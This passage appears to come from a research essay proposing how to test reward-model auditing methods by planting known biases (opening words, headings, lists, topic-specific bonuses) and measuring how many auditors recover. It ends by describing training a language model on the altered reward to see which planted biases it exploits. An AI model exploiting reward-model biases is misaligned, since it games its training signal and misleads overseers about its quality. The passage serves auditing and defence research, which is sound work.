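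Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a trained language model with its original version. They run both on ordinary web text and list the tokens that the trained version predicts more strongly. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without anyone suggesting what to look for. The method studies the language model rather than the reward model, but the one-third figure is a useful baseline for other open-ended methods.

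### A test with planted biases

Reverse correlation needs a similar test with known answers. Wang and colleagues ran a small one on the first step of their own search, in which a language model proposes attributes that the reward model might favour. They altered a reward model's scores to favour three attributes: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings and using lists. The language model proposed the right attribute most often when some responses had it and some didn't. It also proposed the right attribute when random noise almost hid the bonus, which suggests that it was partly guessing familiar biases instead of learning from the scores. A fair test should therefore include biases that are hard to guess.

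The simplest way to plant biases is to add them to the score of an existing reward model:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_k b_k\, A_k(x,y)$$

Here $A_k$ is 1 if the response has attribute $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_k$ is the size of the bonus or penalty. Researchers then know the exact size of every planted effect. However, a reward model might not learn such clean, all-or-nothing preferences from data. In a second version of the test, researchers could change the labels in the preference data, train a new reward model, and check that it had learned each bias before testing it.

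Twenty planted biases would be enough to cover the main difficulties. Some attributes should be common in ordinary responses and others should occur once in 10,000. Some should always appear in the same place, while others can appear anywhere. A few should affect the score only in combination with another attribute, such as an apology that raises the score only in a refusal, and a few should apply only to one topic.

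The auditors running the probe should not know the list. They should get a fixed number of scores, perhaps 100,000, and other auditors should get the same number for an automated search like the one by Wang and colleagues. The comparison should also count any rewriting and judging, since an automated search relies heavily on both.

False positives are harder to count than discoveries because the original reward model has biases of its own, so a reported bias that nobody planted may still be real. Each report should therefore go through a new test with double rewriting and count as false only if it fails. Suppose 20 biases are planted and a probe reports 15, of which 11 are planted, two are real preferences of the original model and two fail the new test. The probe has found 55% of the planted biases, and 13% of its reports are false. With only 20 planted biases, the 95% confidence interval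 for the share it finds runs from about 34% to 74%, so a small difference between two methods would be weak evidence that one is better.

Random masking and word changes should be good at detecting common features that have a steady effect, and poor at detecting rare phrases and preferences that depend on the whole response. Random attribute changes should recover nearly every planted bias on the auditors' list and none of the others. For the open-ended part of the search, an auditor could start from high-scoring responses, such as the best of 1,000 for each prompt, instead of ordinary ones, and randomly remove parts of them. This would concentrate the trials on features the selection favoured, but it would require scoring 1,000 responses per prompt before the first trial.

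Finally, the researchers should train a language model on the altered reward and record which planted biases it learns to exploit. It matters little if the probe misses a bias that the model never exploits. The most serious failures are the biases that the probe misses and the model exploits, and a count of recovered biases alone would not identify them.
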